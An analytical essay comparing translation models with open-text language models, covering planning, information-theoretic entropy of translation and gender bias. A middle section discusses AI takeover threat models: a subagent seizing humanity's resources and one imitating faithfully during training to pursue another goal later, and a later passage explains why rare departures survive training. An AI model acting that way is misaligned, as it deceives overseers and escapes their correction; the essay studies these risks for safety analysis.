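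A long forecast is likely to be wrong, but it can still be useful if considering it improves the estimate of the next word, and a byline is evidence even if it isn't proof. The objection seems strong against planning whole paragraphs but weak against planning a phrase. One participant in the debate gave the example of choosing between "a" and "an", which depends on a word that hasn't appeared yet.

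The objection implies that long-range planning would be far more accurate in translation than in open text. The source already contains everything readers couldn't have worked out for themselves, so a translation model can foresee the content of its output to the last sentence. But the model also has less to plan, because someone else has already decided what to say and in what order.

The participants also disagreed about what would count as worrying. One suggested that GPT-3 might weigh several directions for a text in parallel, such as a happy or a sad ending, and choose the next word accordingly. The proponent of the search argument was more concerned about a general procedure that the network could reuse in unexpected domains. For example, a network that learned to look ahead to predict solutions to chess problems might also plan elsewhere. Habits about rhymes and articles would be much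 harder to reuse this way.

### What researchers have found inside language models

Later experiments have tested both rhyme and the choice between "a" and "an". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning a couplet only if it represents the rhyming word in advance and that representation influences the words leading up to it.

The best-known evidence of planning comes from the same Anthropic research as the citation example. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the middle of the line as well as the ending, so that the line led up to "habit". The researchers also injected a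 planned word, either "rabbit" or "green", into 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with that word.

Having two candidates active at once is closer to internal search than holding a single rhyme in memory. But it doesn't show that the model compared how well each line would turn out, since rhyme and meaning may just have activated "rabbit" more strongly. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may often improvise, or their method may have missed some plans.

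*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) applies a strict definition of planning to Qwen-3, a family of open models, at five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A model counts as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept, and that representation causes it to produce both the later word (forward planning) and earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). A model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 would fail this test, although its future output is easy to predict.

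One of their prompts was "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", the more common article. The largest chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it. Features for "accountant" were active before the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. When a model got the article wrong, multiplying the activity of these features by five often corrected it. Neither change had much effect where the right answer was "a", presumably because a model can get those cases right by choosing the more common article.

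Planning a word and using the plan were separate abilities. Given a prompt in which four of five dogs leave, some of the smaller models could work out that one remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog". Hanna and Ameisen also tried Spanish sentences in which the noun that follows determines whether to write "el" or "la", a choice that translators into Spanish make constantly. These experiments were less successful. The features they found represented the noun in English, which has no grammatical gender.

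Couplets showed much less planning. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines, and the largest Qwen-3 model completed about 60% of them with a proper rhyme. It generally began the second line without a plan. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending directed its attention back to the first line, where it picked up the rhyming sound. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the second line's final word, so there was forward planning. The words before it changed too, but they didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original words did.

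These results give some support to both sides of the 2020 debate. Predictors do look ahead, but the models that Hanna and Ameisen tested seem to learn this separately for each kind of case. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model learns to plan where planning reduces its loss enough to justify the capacity, an explanation that fits planning for "a" and "an" better than planning in poetry. If so, a translation model should learn to plan German verbs, since they affect a large share of German sentences. A small model might even learn this sooner if it didn't have to use capacity on the rest of open text.

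Perhaps neither kind of training encourages much planning, because the network predicts each word from the correct text so far, not from its own earlier choices. If it fails to anticipate "accountant" and prefers "a", the training text supplies "an" anyway, just as a reference translation supplies "hat" or "ist". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs could create more pressure to plan, because the model would then have to continue from the words it had chosen.

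Some language models also seem to plan when they write arguments. When a prompt hints at a wrong answer, they often write reasoning that ends in that answer. *What's the plan?* treats this as evidence of implicit planning, because a model that rationalises an answer must have represented it before the reasoning began. A model translating an argument doesn't have to choose the conclusion, because the source text supplies it.

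None of these experiments compares training objectives. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Qwen-3 models in the main experiments had all learned from open text and then been through instruction training. The experiments show that language models can plan over short distances, but not how much of that ability a network trained only on sentence pairs would lack.

### Modelling authors

Predicting what people write often requires a network to represent their aims, whereas planning a rhyme doesn't. On one influential view, a language model infers from a text what its author probably believes and wants, and uses this to predict the next words. A hotel review that opens with a complaint about noise probably comes from a disappointed guest, and a model that represents this disappointment can predict a low rating. The next document may be the hotel owner's reply, which calls for representing different beliefs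 and wishes.

This gives an open-text model a lot of experience with goals, but those goals belong to the authors and change from one text to the next. A goal of the network's own would stay the same when the author changed, and the network would need something more to have one. A translation model has less use for representing the guest's wishes, since the rating is already in the source.

A good predictor need not work like the people it predicts. The network that unscrambles the password would do something that no author did. It also has to predict every author in the corpus, rather than write as one person, and to do so without some of the facts those authors knew. Its internal methods could therefore be unlike human thought even where its output looks human.

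### Whether imitation is already safe enough

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that strange internal methods wouldn't make an imitation learner a threat to humanity's survival. An imitation learner is a system that learns to predict what a human would do or write in a given context. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would therefore imitate humans extremely poorly, and training on human behaviour pushes strongly against poor imitation.

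The obvious worry is that part of the network might develop a goal and take over the rest. Cohen and Hutter reconstruct an argument for this from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Predicting people well sometimes requires choosing what to pay attention to and think about. Some part of the network, which Cohen and Hutter call a subagent, has to make these choices with the goal of predicting accurately. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with all of humanity's resources, so the subagent would try to seize them.

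Their reply turns on what the subagent would believe about its own actions. To choose between actions, it needs some model of their consequences. Cohen and Hutter describe two candidates:

- Model N covers only what the subagent's actions do within the computation that produces the current prediction. Once the prediction is complete, there is nothing more to model.
- Model M also covers what the actions do to the outside world, by way of a particular computer on Earth.

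Both models fit the subagent's past experience. Computers are built so that a calculation has no outside effects until it produces its output, and the subagent has no interest in what happens after that. Cohen and Hutter argue that Model N is much simpler, so the subagent will adopt it and never consider acting on the world.

Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M requires more than the detailed picture of Earth that a network already has if it predicts people well, even though that picture includes the computer running the network. A subagent has to evaluate actions it won't take as well as the one it will, and the picture contains only the action it actually takes. To work out what would happen if it did something else, the subagent would need an extra rule for altering the computer's state within the picture. In Model N, it only has to change one variable in a simple calculation.

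They also consider a subagent that imitates people faithfully during training in order to survive and pursue another goal later. During training, the only useful thing it could do is approve the output of the part of the network that does the imitating, and a fixed setting would do that just as well. Further training would therefore tend to repurpose the subagent's weights for something more useful, and the subagent could do little to prevent this because approval is its only safe option.

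The reasoning about Models N and M seems persuasive for training on fixed text, where a prediction never affects what the network has to predict next. But it depends on an assumption about which of two beliefs is simpler for a large network, which nobody knows how to measure directly. It is also much less persuasive if training lets a model's outputs affect its later inputs, because a subagent would then have evidence of effects beyond the current calculation. Cohen and Hutter limit their claim to imitation and complain that people have carried over arguments about reinforcement learning without checking that they still apply.

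If Cohen and Hutter are right, training a model to translate does little more to reduce the risk of human extinction than training it on open text. A model trained on reference translations imitates human translators, and one trained on open text imitates writers in general, so the same argument covers both. Translation may still have an advantage where less is at stake. Some people write fraudulent letters, so a model that faithfully imitates people in general would sometimes compose new ones. A translation model would produce a fraudulent letter only if somebody had already written it.

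At least one alignment researcher publicly defended a similar view but has since rejected it. He had believed that reinforcement learning made language models potentially dangerous, and that a model trained on text would, with a little fine-tuning, become a superhuman assistant and remain safe. He now thinks he failed to consider what superhuman usefulness would require. To do original research, a system has to overcome obstacles that nobody foresaw, which means choosing actions for their expected outcomes. Any system that can do this contains some goal-directed computation, however it was trained.

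A commenter replied that such a system needs the ability to pursue goals, but might pursue different ones in different contexts. The researcher accepted the distinction but doubted that this would last. He argued that a person who ignored free money every Tuesday would regret it on Wednesday and try to change, and he expected a capable AI to remove inconsistencies among its goals in a similar way. It is much less clear that a network would do this. The person remembers Tuesday and wants the money on both days, but a predictor whose aims come from the text in front of it may have no such memory or lasting desire.

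His argument gives translation more of an advantage than Cohen and Hutter's does. A translator's obstacles are in the text, such as an untranslatable pun or a pronoun with two possible referents, and it can overcome them without bringing about anything in the world. A translation model could therefore become superhuman at translating without the ability that worries him. For the same reason, it wouldn't be able to do the research he had hoped to get from language models.

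## How many choices a source text leaves open

A source text usually determines what a translation is about but not how it is worded. *How Much Information Does a Human Translator Add to the Original?* (Zoph, Ghazvininejad and Knight, 2015) prints eleven human translations of one Chinese sentence about recent fighting. One translator wrote "Last week's fight took at least 12 lives", and another wrote "At least 12 persons died in the fighting last week." All eleven report the same deaths in different words. The argument that translation leaves a network less room for its own goals depends partly on how much the wording can vary, which information theory can measure in bits.

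### Entropy with and without the source

Let $X$ be the source text and $Y$ its translation. The entropy of $Y$ is the average number of bits needed to specify the translation to someone who knows how probable each text is but hasn't seen the source:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_{y} p(y) \log_2 p(y).$$

With eight equally probable texts, this is 3 bits. It is lower if some of the eight are more probable than others. The conditional entropy is the average number of bits still needed once the same person has the source:

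$$H(Y \mid X) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log_2 p(y \mid x).$$

The mutual information, $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$, is the number of bits the source supplies about the translation. $H(Y \mid X)$ would be zero if every source had only one possible translation, and it would equal $H(Y)$ if the source gave no information about the translation.

*The word entropy of natural languages* (2016) gives an example. German has six forms of "the", so if all six are equally probable, choosing one takes $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits. In the other direction, all six become "the", so there is nothing to choose. The conditional entropy of the translation given the source therefore depends on the direction of translation and on how much of the source the translator has. In "The woman is sleeping", the noun and its role in the sentence require "die", so a translator with the whole sentence has no choice of article.

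Nobody knows the true probabilities $p(y \mid x)$. Researchers substitute a model's probabilities $q(y \mid x)$ and measure the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log_2 q(y \mid x) = H(Y \mid X) + \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}.$$

The last term is zero if the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise, so cross-entropy is an upper bound on the true entropy. Suppose translators choose equally often between two versions of a sentence, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. A model that gives the two versions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a cross-entropy of about 1.74 bits. The extra 0.74 bits come from the model's error, not from the translators' freedom.

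The translation loss, averaged over sentence pairs and expressed in bits, is this same cross-entropy. For "Llegó la bruja verde", the loss of 0.77 with natural logarithms is about 1.1 bits. A fair estimate has to use text the model hasn't trained on, because a model that had memorised the reference translations would need almost no bits for them.

### How much a human translator adds

Zoph and colleagues turned the measurement into a compression task. They took nearly two million matching Spanish and English passages from European Parliament proceedings and asked how small a file could reproduce the English for someone who already had the Spanish. The file had to include the program that unpacks it and any dictionary the program used, so that no one could hide the whole translation in the dictionary.

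Their program predicts the English one character at a time and uses about $-\log_2 q$ bits to encode a character to which it gave probability $q$. It combines predictions based only on the preceding English characters with predictions based on a table of word translations, which it builds up as it works through the corpus, and an estimate of which Spanish word the translator has reached. In one of their examples, the Spanish is "Pido que hagamos un minuto de silencio" and the English so far is "I should like to ob". Someone who can read "minuto de silencio" will guess "observe" straight away.

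The English text compressed to 48.5 megabytes (1.32 bits per character) without the Spanish and to 35.0 megabytes (0.95 bits per character) with it. The Spanish text compressed to 51.4 megabytes, so by this estimate the translators produced at most 68.1% as much information as the original speakers.

That seems far too much for people who were only supposed to say the same thing in English, and Zoph and colleagues thought so too. Their translation component used methods from about 1996 and couldn't, for example, track which Spanish words the English had already covered. To see how much better a predictor could do, they had people play a guessing game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had invented to measure the entropy of English. A player guesses the next character until the guess is right, and the experimenter records the number of guesses for each character. Someone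 who guessed in exactly the same way could reconstruct the text from these numbers, so they contain all the information in the text, and their entropy gives an upper estimate of the text's entropy.

Four bilingual people guessed a 502-character passage as a team, using the Spanish text and a Google translation. Their guesses gave an estimate of 0.51 bits per character. For people who had neither, the estimate for the same passage was 1.61 bits per character.

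In *Humans Outperform Machines at the Bilingual Shannon Game*, Ghazvininejad and Knight (2016) repeated the game with more players and collected over 2,000 guesses in each condition. With the Spanish available, individuals guessed the next character on the first try 90.5% of the time, and a team 94.3%. From these guesses, they estimated the conditional entropy at between 0.21 and 0.48 bits per character. The same method had overestimated a compression program's known performance by about 13%, so they suggest a true value near 0.42. Their figure for English alone is 1.25 bits per character.

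| Predictor | Bits per character without the Spanish | Bits per character with the Spanish | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression program (Zoph and colleagues) | 1.32 | 0.95 | 72% |
| People, 502 characters (Zoph and colleagues) | 1.61 | 0.51 | 32% |
| People, larger game (Ghazvininejad and Knight) | 1.25 | 0.42 | 34% |

The people extracted much more from the Spanish than the program did, which suggests that most of the program's 0.95 bits arose because it lacked information about Spanish and the world. At the last row's rates, an average English passage in this corpus (about 150 characters) would take about 188 bits to specify without the Spanish and 63 with it, so the Spanish supplies roughly two-thirds of the information.

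These figures are rough because they come from a few pages of parliamentary speech, and the players in the larger game worked on different passages. The difference between the two columns is also an unreliable estimate of the mutual information, because each column may be too high, so the difference could be too large or too small.

Translators lose information as well as adding it. The bits needed for both texts together are the same whichever text comes first, so

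$$H(Y \mid X) + H(X) = H(X \mid Y) + H(Y).$$

Ghazvininejad and Knight use this to estimate how much of the exact Spanish wording a reader of the English couldn't recover. With a compression program's figures for the two languages, they get $1.26 + 0.42 - 1.39 = 0.29$ bits per character. Using their human figure of 1.25 for English instead would give 0.43, so the result is sensitive to the method. One of the two quantities can also be zero when the other isn't. Persian has separate words for a mother's brother and a father's brother, so a translator of "uncle" has to add information, but a reader can recover "uncle" from either Persian word.

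More recently, *Translation Entropy* (2025) measured the information that translation systems lose. It changes one token in a source sentence and counts how many of the resulting sentences an encoder-decoder translator still translates identically. When two tokens change, the count is proportional to the product of the counts for each token alone. Despite its name, this measure is closer to $H(X \mid Y)$ than to $H(Y \mid X)$. Many sources may share one translation even if each could also be translated in many other ways.

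### What neural translators leave open

Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how well encoder-decoder networks predicted reference translations they hadn't seen in training. The paper reports perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy in bits per token. A perplexity of 4 means the next token was as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely ones. The English-French network had a perplexity of 2.56, or about 1.4 bits per token, and the English-German network had a perplexity of 6.36, or about 2.7 bits per token.

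For a translation of 25 tokens, the totals are about 34 bits for French and 67 for German. If all possible translations were equally probable, 34 bits would pick out one from 16 billion, and 67 bits one from more than $10^{20}$. Choosing 25 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 40,000 would take 382 bits. The French sentence is therefore far from random but also far from fully determined. The reduction from 382 bits comes partly from the rules of French and partly from the source.

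Entropy depends on how probable each translation is as well as on how many there are, so an English sentence doesn't necessarily have 16 billion good French translations. Suppose one translation has a probability of one half, and a million others share the rest equally. The entropy is then about 11 bits, the same as for 2,000 equally likely translations, even though a translator would choose the first one half the time.

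Real distributions seem to have roughly this shape. Ott and colleagues drew 10,000 random translations of each sentence from the English-French network, and together these covered only 24.9% of the network's probability on average. Beam search found five texts that held 14.6%, and 200 that held 22.4%. So a few translations have a substantial share, while most of the probability is spread over a vast number of very unlikely texts. The spread depends heavily on sentence length, and for some very short sentences, 200 texts held nearly all of the probability.

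### Human variety and the network's own

Here, target entropy means the entropy of the human texts a model trains on, such as translations, and policy entropy means the entropy of the model's own outputs. The two would be equal in a perfectly trained model, but a real model's policy entropy can be higher or lower than its target entropy.

Ott and colleagues hired ten translators for each language to write new translations of 500 English sentences. They used BLEU to measure how much two translations of the same sentence overlapped. Two human translations into French scored 44.5 on average, and two random outputs from the network scored 28.6. For German, the scores were 32.1 and 24.2. The networks' translations varied more than the human ones. Much of the probability that the 10,000 samples missed therefore likely belongs to texts that no translator would write.

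The network's probabilities did closely match the human frequencies for at least one sentence, "(The President cut off the speaker)". It occurs almost 800 times in the English-French training data, with 36 different French translations, so the entropy of that set can't exceed $\log_2 36$, or about 5.2 bits. But the network had hundreds of examples of this sentence to learn from. For most sentences, a network has one reference and has to infer the range of alternatives from other sentences.

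Even a perfect match would not explain why the human translations differ. Some are paraphrases of each other. Others differ because the source omits a fact that the target language requires, such as the mechanic's gender in Italian. Faulty training data adds more variation, including "translations" that copy the source.

A translation model's probabilities can be ambiguous in a similar way. Stahlberg and Kumar (2022), in *Jam or Cream First?*, point out that a model might give two translations a probability of 0.5 each because both are right, or because only one is right and the model can't distinguish it from the other. Ordinary output probabilities must add up to 1, so they look the same in both cases. Stahlberg and Kumar instead trained translation models to give each possible next token its own probability of being acceptable, so that two good continuations could both score close to 1.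 This raised BLEU by 1% to 9% across six translation directions, which suggests that making good translations share probability does some harm. The ambiguity also means that high policy entropy isn't necessarily evidence that the source allows many good translations, since a model that interprets the source poorly will have high entropy too.

### Why bits per token are a poor yardstick

Ott and colleagues' perplexity is about twice as high for German as for French, but this doesn't establish that translators into German have twice as much freedom. The German network may have been worse at predicting because it trained on 4.5 million sentence pairs, while the French one trained on 35.5 million. The researchers also measured the two perplexities on different sentences and with different vocabularies. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference between the languages, but these figures can't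 isolate it.

Even within one language, the average number of bits per token depends on how the tokeniser divides the text. Suppose a translation takes 34 bits to specify and one tokeniser divides it into 25 tokens. Another tokeniser that splits words more finely might produce 50. The average would fall from about 1.4 bits per token to 0.7, but the translator's freedom would not change.

Counting characters avoids this problem, but the count still depends on the language. In *Estimating and Comparing Entropies Across Written Natural Languages Using PPM Compression*, Behr, Fossum and colleagues compressed translations of the same document into languages including Arabic, Chinese and Russian. The compressed files were roughly equal in size, although the originals varied widely. A language that needs fewer characters for the same content therefore tends to have more bits per character, so the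 total number of bits in a whole text is a safer basis for comparison.

For the same reasons, the gap between a translator's perplexity and that of a general language model on web pages is a poor measure of the source's effect. The compression experiment is a much better test because it measures the same English text in the same units with and without the Spanish, but its predictor was weak. Ott and colleagues' networks are also old and small by current standards, and a model that predicts references better would lower their estimates of 34 and 67 bits. On average, no model can lower them below the true entropy.

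### A task with fewer choices

Grammar correction, like translation, starts from a source text. The system receives a sentence with mistakes and has to produce a correct version. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compared the two tasks using networks with the same architecture and size settings.

They first measured how much people disagree. Given $n$ reference texts $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for one source, their uncertainty score is the average edit distance between two references, divided by the average length of a reference:

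$$u = \frac{2}{(n-1)\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i|} \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \sum_{j=i+1}^{n} d_{\text{edit}}(y_i, y_j).$$

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Counting in words, turning "llegó la bruja verde" into "la bruja verde llegó" takes two edits, deleting "llegó" from the front and inserting it at the end. Each text has four words, so $u = 2/4 = 0.5$. The score is high even though the two sentences mean the same thing. Stahlberg and colleagues chose edit distance because they wanted to capture free variation in wording, which better measures of translation quality try to ignore.

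English-German translation had a clearly higher $u$ than grammar correction at every sentence length. This is expected, because most of an ungrammatical sentence is usually fine and the corrector can leave it alone. In both tasks, longer sentences had a higher $u$.

The networks' probabilities differed in the same direction. In grammar correction, the most probable output received 40% of the probability on average, and in one of the two test sets, ten outputs covered more than half of the probability for about three-quarters of the sentences. In translation, even 1,000 outputs reached half for only a tiny fraction of sentences. Within translation, sentences on which the human translators disagreed more also tended to have less probability in their 100 best outputs, with a correlation of $-0.53$. Some of this is due to length, but the trend remained among sentences of similar length.

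How predictable the output is depends on how much of it the source determines, not just on whether there is a source, since both tasks train the model to predict an output from one. Stahlberg and colleagues also found that beam search had more trouble finding the most probable output on the more open task.

### Tasks with more choices

*The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding* (Arora, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2023) looked at tasks that leave the writer more freedom. The researchers ran networks on human-written text and recorded the entropy of each next-token prediction, averaged over a few neighbouring positions. This average stayed fairly level through a text, within a band they call the stable entropy zone.

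The level can be almost as high when a source constrains the output as it is on open text. A network that summarised news articles had a level of about 4.0 bits per token, and a dialogue model had 3.8, compared with 4.2 for the open-text model GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia. Another open-text model, OPT, had 5.5 on the same Wikipedia data, so the two open-text models differed more from each other than GPT-2 XL did from the summarisation or dialogue model. The networks differ in many other ways, so these figures can't be used to rank the tasks.

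The tasks differed more clearly when the networks generated the text themselves. Arora and colleagues used beam search with five partial outputs and counted how often the entropy fell below the normal band. This happened at 8% to 10% of positions in translation, 12% to 15% in summarisation, 19% to 30% in dialogue, and 59% to 69% in continuing an open text.

The drops in entropy in open text were a sign of repetition. GPT-2 XL, continuing an article about a Michigan highway, wrote almost the same sentence about a road designation for one decade after another. Once a text starts repeating, the next token is easy to predict and entropy falls sharply. A translation model has less opportunity to get stuck like this, presumably because each part of the source gives it something new to say.

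This is evidence that a source keeps the output on course, which is slightly different from limiting the number of good outputs. The models that continued text were also decoder-only, while the others were encoder-decoders. Still, summarisation and dialogue fall between translation and open text, as expected from how much the writer has to decide. Someone summarising an article chooses which of its facts to keep, and someone answering a question in conversation chooses which facts to give.

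### Where translation falls

Exact copying leaves the least freedom of any task, with a conditional entropy of zero. Grammar correction leaves more and translation more still, an order that Stahlberg and colleagues' experiments support well. Free continuation of a text leaves the most. The compression and guessing experiments are good evidence that it leaves much more than translation, because in them the Spanish text removed a large part of the uncertainty about the English. Summarisation and dialogue probably fall between translation and free continuation, but the evidence for their exact places is thinner.

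The order also leaves out a lot of variation within each task. A set phrase in a contract may have one accepted translation, while a limerick may have hundreds, with none clearly best. A continuation can be highly constrained too, as when a text stops one word before the end of a well-known proverb.

The comparison so far is between texts of the same length. At 0.42 bits per character, translating a novel of 500,000 characters would involve about 210,000 bits of choice. Writing an original letter of 2,000 characters, at 1.25 bits per character, would involve 2,500. A novel isn't a parliamentary debate, so the true rates may be quite different, but they would have to differ enormously for the letter to involve more choice than the translation. A translator has much less freedom than an author in each sentence but can still make a very large number of choices over a whole book.

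## Whether few free choices leave a model little room for preferences

The low entropy of translation suggests an argument that a translation model can hardly have preferences of its own:

1. The source text nearly fixes the output.
2. A preference can show only where the output is free.
3. Training penalises departures from what human translators write.
4. The model therefore has little scope to act on a preference and little reason to form one.

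### How far the source fixes the output

The first step is only partly true, since the English-French network of Ott and colleagues still needed about 34 bits to specify a 25-token translation. Most of these bits probably concern phrasing, and they may seem unimportant because a model that prefers "begin" to "start" does no harm.

But a model's paraphrases can pass on its preferences even when the meaning is fixed. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) studied paraphrasing, which resembles translation within a single language. Gisler and colleagues instructed a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love dolphins and then had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words connected with dolphins. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000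 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it to name its favourite animal. It chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model with no such instruction. The effect was almost as large (18 points) when the sentences being paraphrased insulted dolphins.

The preference came from a prompt, and the effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested. Still, the preference left a trace in the wording that the filters missed, even though the meaning was fixed. The second step is therefore true only if "show" includes traces that no reader would notice. A model's leanings can also show where the source allows only one correct translation, because the model can mistranslate.

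### What a lean costs in training

Suppose translators choose equally often between two synonyms, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Its average loss on this choice is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 0.6 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 0.4 \approx 1.03 \text{ bits}.$$

A model that matched the translators would have a loss of 1 bit, so the lean adds about 0.03 bits per choice. That is very little compared with 34 bits for the sentence, but it is added every time the choice recurs. Over 100 occurrences it comes to about 3 bits, so the matching model typically gives the translators' actual choices about eight times the probability that the leaning model does. The training data therefore provide plenty of evidence against a lean in common words.

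Ott and colleagues tested this directly. They picked ten words that each appeared thousands of times in the target text, and replaced each occurrence with one of two substitutes at a chosen rate. They trained a network on the altered text and sampled translations from it at random. The substitutes appeared at very nearly the chosen rate, so the third step holds up well for common choices, at least under supervised training. Reinforcement learning has no such penalty unless developers add one.

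Rare departures are different. Suppose a model translates normally except on one sentence in a million, where it gives the reference translation only a millionth of the probability it should. This costs about 20 bits on that sentence, since $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 20$. Averaged over all sentences, it costs

$$\frac{20}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.00002 \text{ bits per sentence}.$$

A 60/40 lean on one word in every sentence raises the training loss nearly 1,500 times as much. Ott and colleagues' English-French training set would contain about 36 of these rare sentences, and their smaller English-German set would contain four or five.

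A rare departure is possible because it adds little to the average loss, but that doesn't make it likely to survive training. Whenever one of the rare sentences came up, the error would be large and the update would push against the departure. The network would also need some way to recognise these sentences, and learning one wouldn't improve its ordinary translations. The loss covers only training pairs, so a departure on inputs unlike anything in the training data would add nothing to it. What the model does on those inputs depends on how it generalises.

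### What low entropy adds

Neither calculation depends on a source text. A language model that departs from human writing in one document in a million, with 20 bits of extra loss on that document, also raises its average loss by only 0.00002 bits per document. The argument favours translation over open text only if low entropy makes some further difference.

The number of free choices does make a difference, because a model's preference for one word adds more to its training loss where people agree on which word to use. Suppose translators choose between words A and B. The first column below gives how often they choose A, and the other columns give the loss added when the model's probability for A is too low.

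| Translators who use A | Cost if the model is 1 point too low (bits) | Cost if it is 10 points too low (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0003 | 0.029 |
| 90% | 0.0008 | 0.053 |
| 99% | 0.0045 | 0.117 |
| 100% | 0.0145 | 0.152 |

Shifting one percentage point of probability toward a preferred word raises the expected training loss about fifty times as much when translators all agree on a different word as when they are evenly split between the two. Since the source text settles many words that would be open in free writing, training constrains a translation model more per word than a general text predictor. This limits small, frequent preferences, but not one that appears in only one sentence in a million.

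Low entropy also makes the output easier to check. Anyone who can read both languages will notice if "the committee approved the plan" becomes "the committee rejected the plan". If a language model writes an original story about a committee, there is no right answer to compare it with.

### Limits on output and limits on computation

The last step of the argument infers what a network contains from what it can express, but low conditional entropy doesn't limit the computation behind an output. The product of two twenty-digit numbers has a conditional entropy of zero given the numbers, yet finding it takes a lot of computation. A list of fair coin tosses has the highest possible entropy for its length, yet the best predictor only has to give heads a probability of one half every time.

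Manna and colleagues found an internal change that had little effect on output. They compared Llama2 with two models built from it. TowerBase was Llama2 trained further on a mixture of ordinary and parallel text, and TowerInstruct was TowerBase trained further on translation instructions. When Llama2 translated a job title that referred to a woman, one attention head gave the feminine pronoun a weight of 0.11. In TowerBase the weight rose to 0.17, but the translations didn't follow the pronoun any better. TowerBase got both sentences of a "he"/"she" pair right in 12.3% of cases, compared with 13.1% for Llama2. TowerInstruct's weight was only slightly higher, at 0.19, but it got both right in 36.7% of cases. Attention weights are weak evidence of what a network uses, as Manna and colleagues acknowledge, but the comparison does suggest that a network can process information differently without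 much effect on its translations.

If a translator's hidden preference never affects an output, it neither raises nor lowers the loss, so supervised training doesn't directly encourage or discourage it. The preference would have to arise as a by-product of something useful. The fourth step is therefore right that translation training does little to encourage such a preference, but low entropy has little to do with this, because the loss doesn't reward the preference in training on open text either.

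### Gender defaults

The masculine default in translation shows up in the output, unlike a hidden preference. Manna and colleagues measured it with WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences that Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) introduced in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. One sentence is "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", where "her" refers to the doctor, so a Spanish translation needs "la doctora". Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial systems on up to eight target languages, and two academic systems on one language each. Google Translate gave the right gender in 53.1% of the Spanish translations and 39.6% of the Italian. All six systems did better on sentences that matched the gender stereotype for the job.

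In most of these sentences the translator has no free choice, so the lean shows up as mistakes. Training may leave it in place partly because sentences in which "she" refers to a mechanic are probably uncommon in parallel corpora, so getting them wrong adds little to the average loss. Later work found the same lean with other source languages. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, a 2025 test of translation from German, reports that it persists in most systems even though German marks the person's gender grammatically.

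Sentences that leave the gender open are a better test of what a model does with a free choice. Manna and colleagues replaced "he" and "she" in WinoMT with "they" and translated the results into Italian. Among the job titles whose gender they could identify, about 85% were masculine for Llama2 and TowerBase, and 75% for TowerInstruct.

Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, drew 128 random translations of each sentence from OPUS-MT instead of looking only at the most probable one. For "The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair," every sample in Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian made the mechanic a man. Their sampling method excludes very improbable tokens, so the feminine form may have had some small probability. But the bias toward the masculine form was clearly in the network's own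 probabilities and was not created by beam search. When "she" replaced "they", 43 of the 128 Spanish samples used the feminine form.

An unbiased model should be more uncertain when the source leaves the gender open than when the source states it. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found the opposite for Spanish and French. The French OPUS-MT model's uncertainty score averaged 1.79 on sentences that stated the gender and 1.43 on those that left it open. The Ukrainian and Russian models were more uncertain when the gender was open, as an unbiased model should be, although they translated less accurately overall.

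Training penalises departures from the corpus, so a model learns whatever leanings the corpus contains even when the loss works as intended. If the human translators in the corpus made mechanics of unspecified gender men 95% of the time, a model that does the same isn't penalised. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) compares a model's choices with official employment statistics rather than with its training text. The test sentences are in Basque, which doesn't mark gender, so a translator into Spanish has to choose one.

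### Narrower vocabulary

The output can also show a preference that the network doesn't have. If translators use one synonym 60% of the time, the network minimizes its loss by giving that synonym a probability of 0.6. But a user who always takes the more probable word will see that synonym every time. In the substitution experiment, Ott and colleagues found that beam search overused the more common substitute in this way, while random sampling did not.

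This probably explains much of the loss of variety that *Lost in Translation* (Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way, 2019) reports in machine translations of European Parliament proceedings. Human translators had translated "picture" into Spanish as "imagen", "imágenes", "visión", "foto" and several other words. The machines used "imagen", the humans' most common choice, even more often, and the rarest alternatives disappeared. On a standard measure of lexical diversity, human translations of the test sentences into French scored 124.2, a transformer's scored 119.0, and those of an older kind of neural network scored 106.1.

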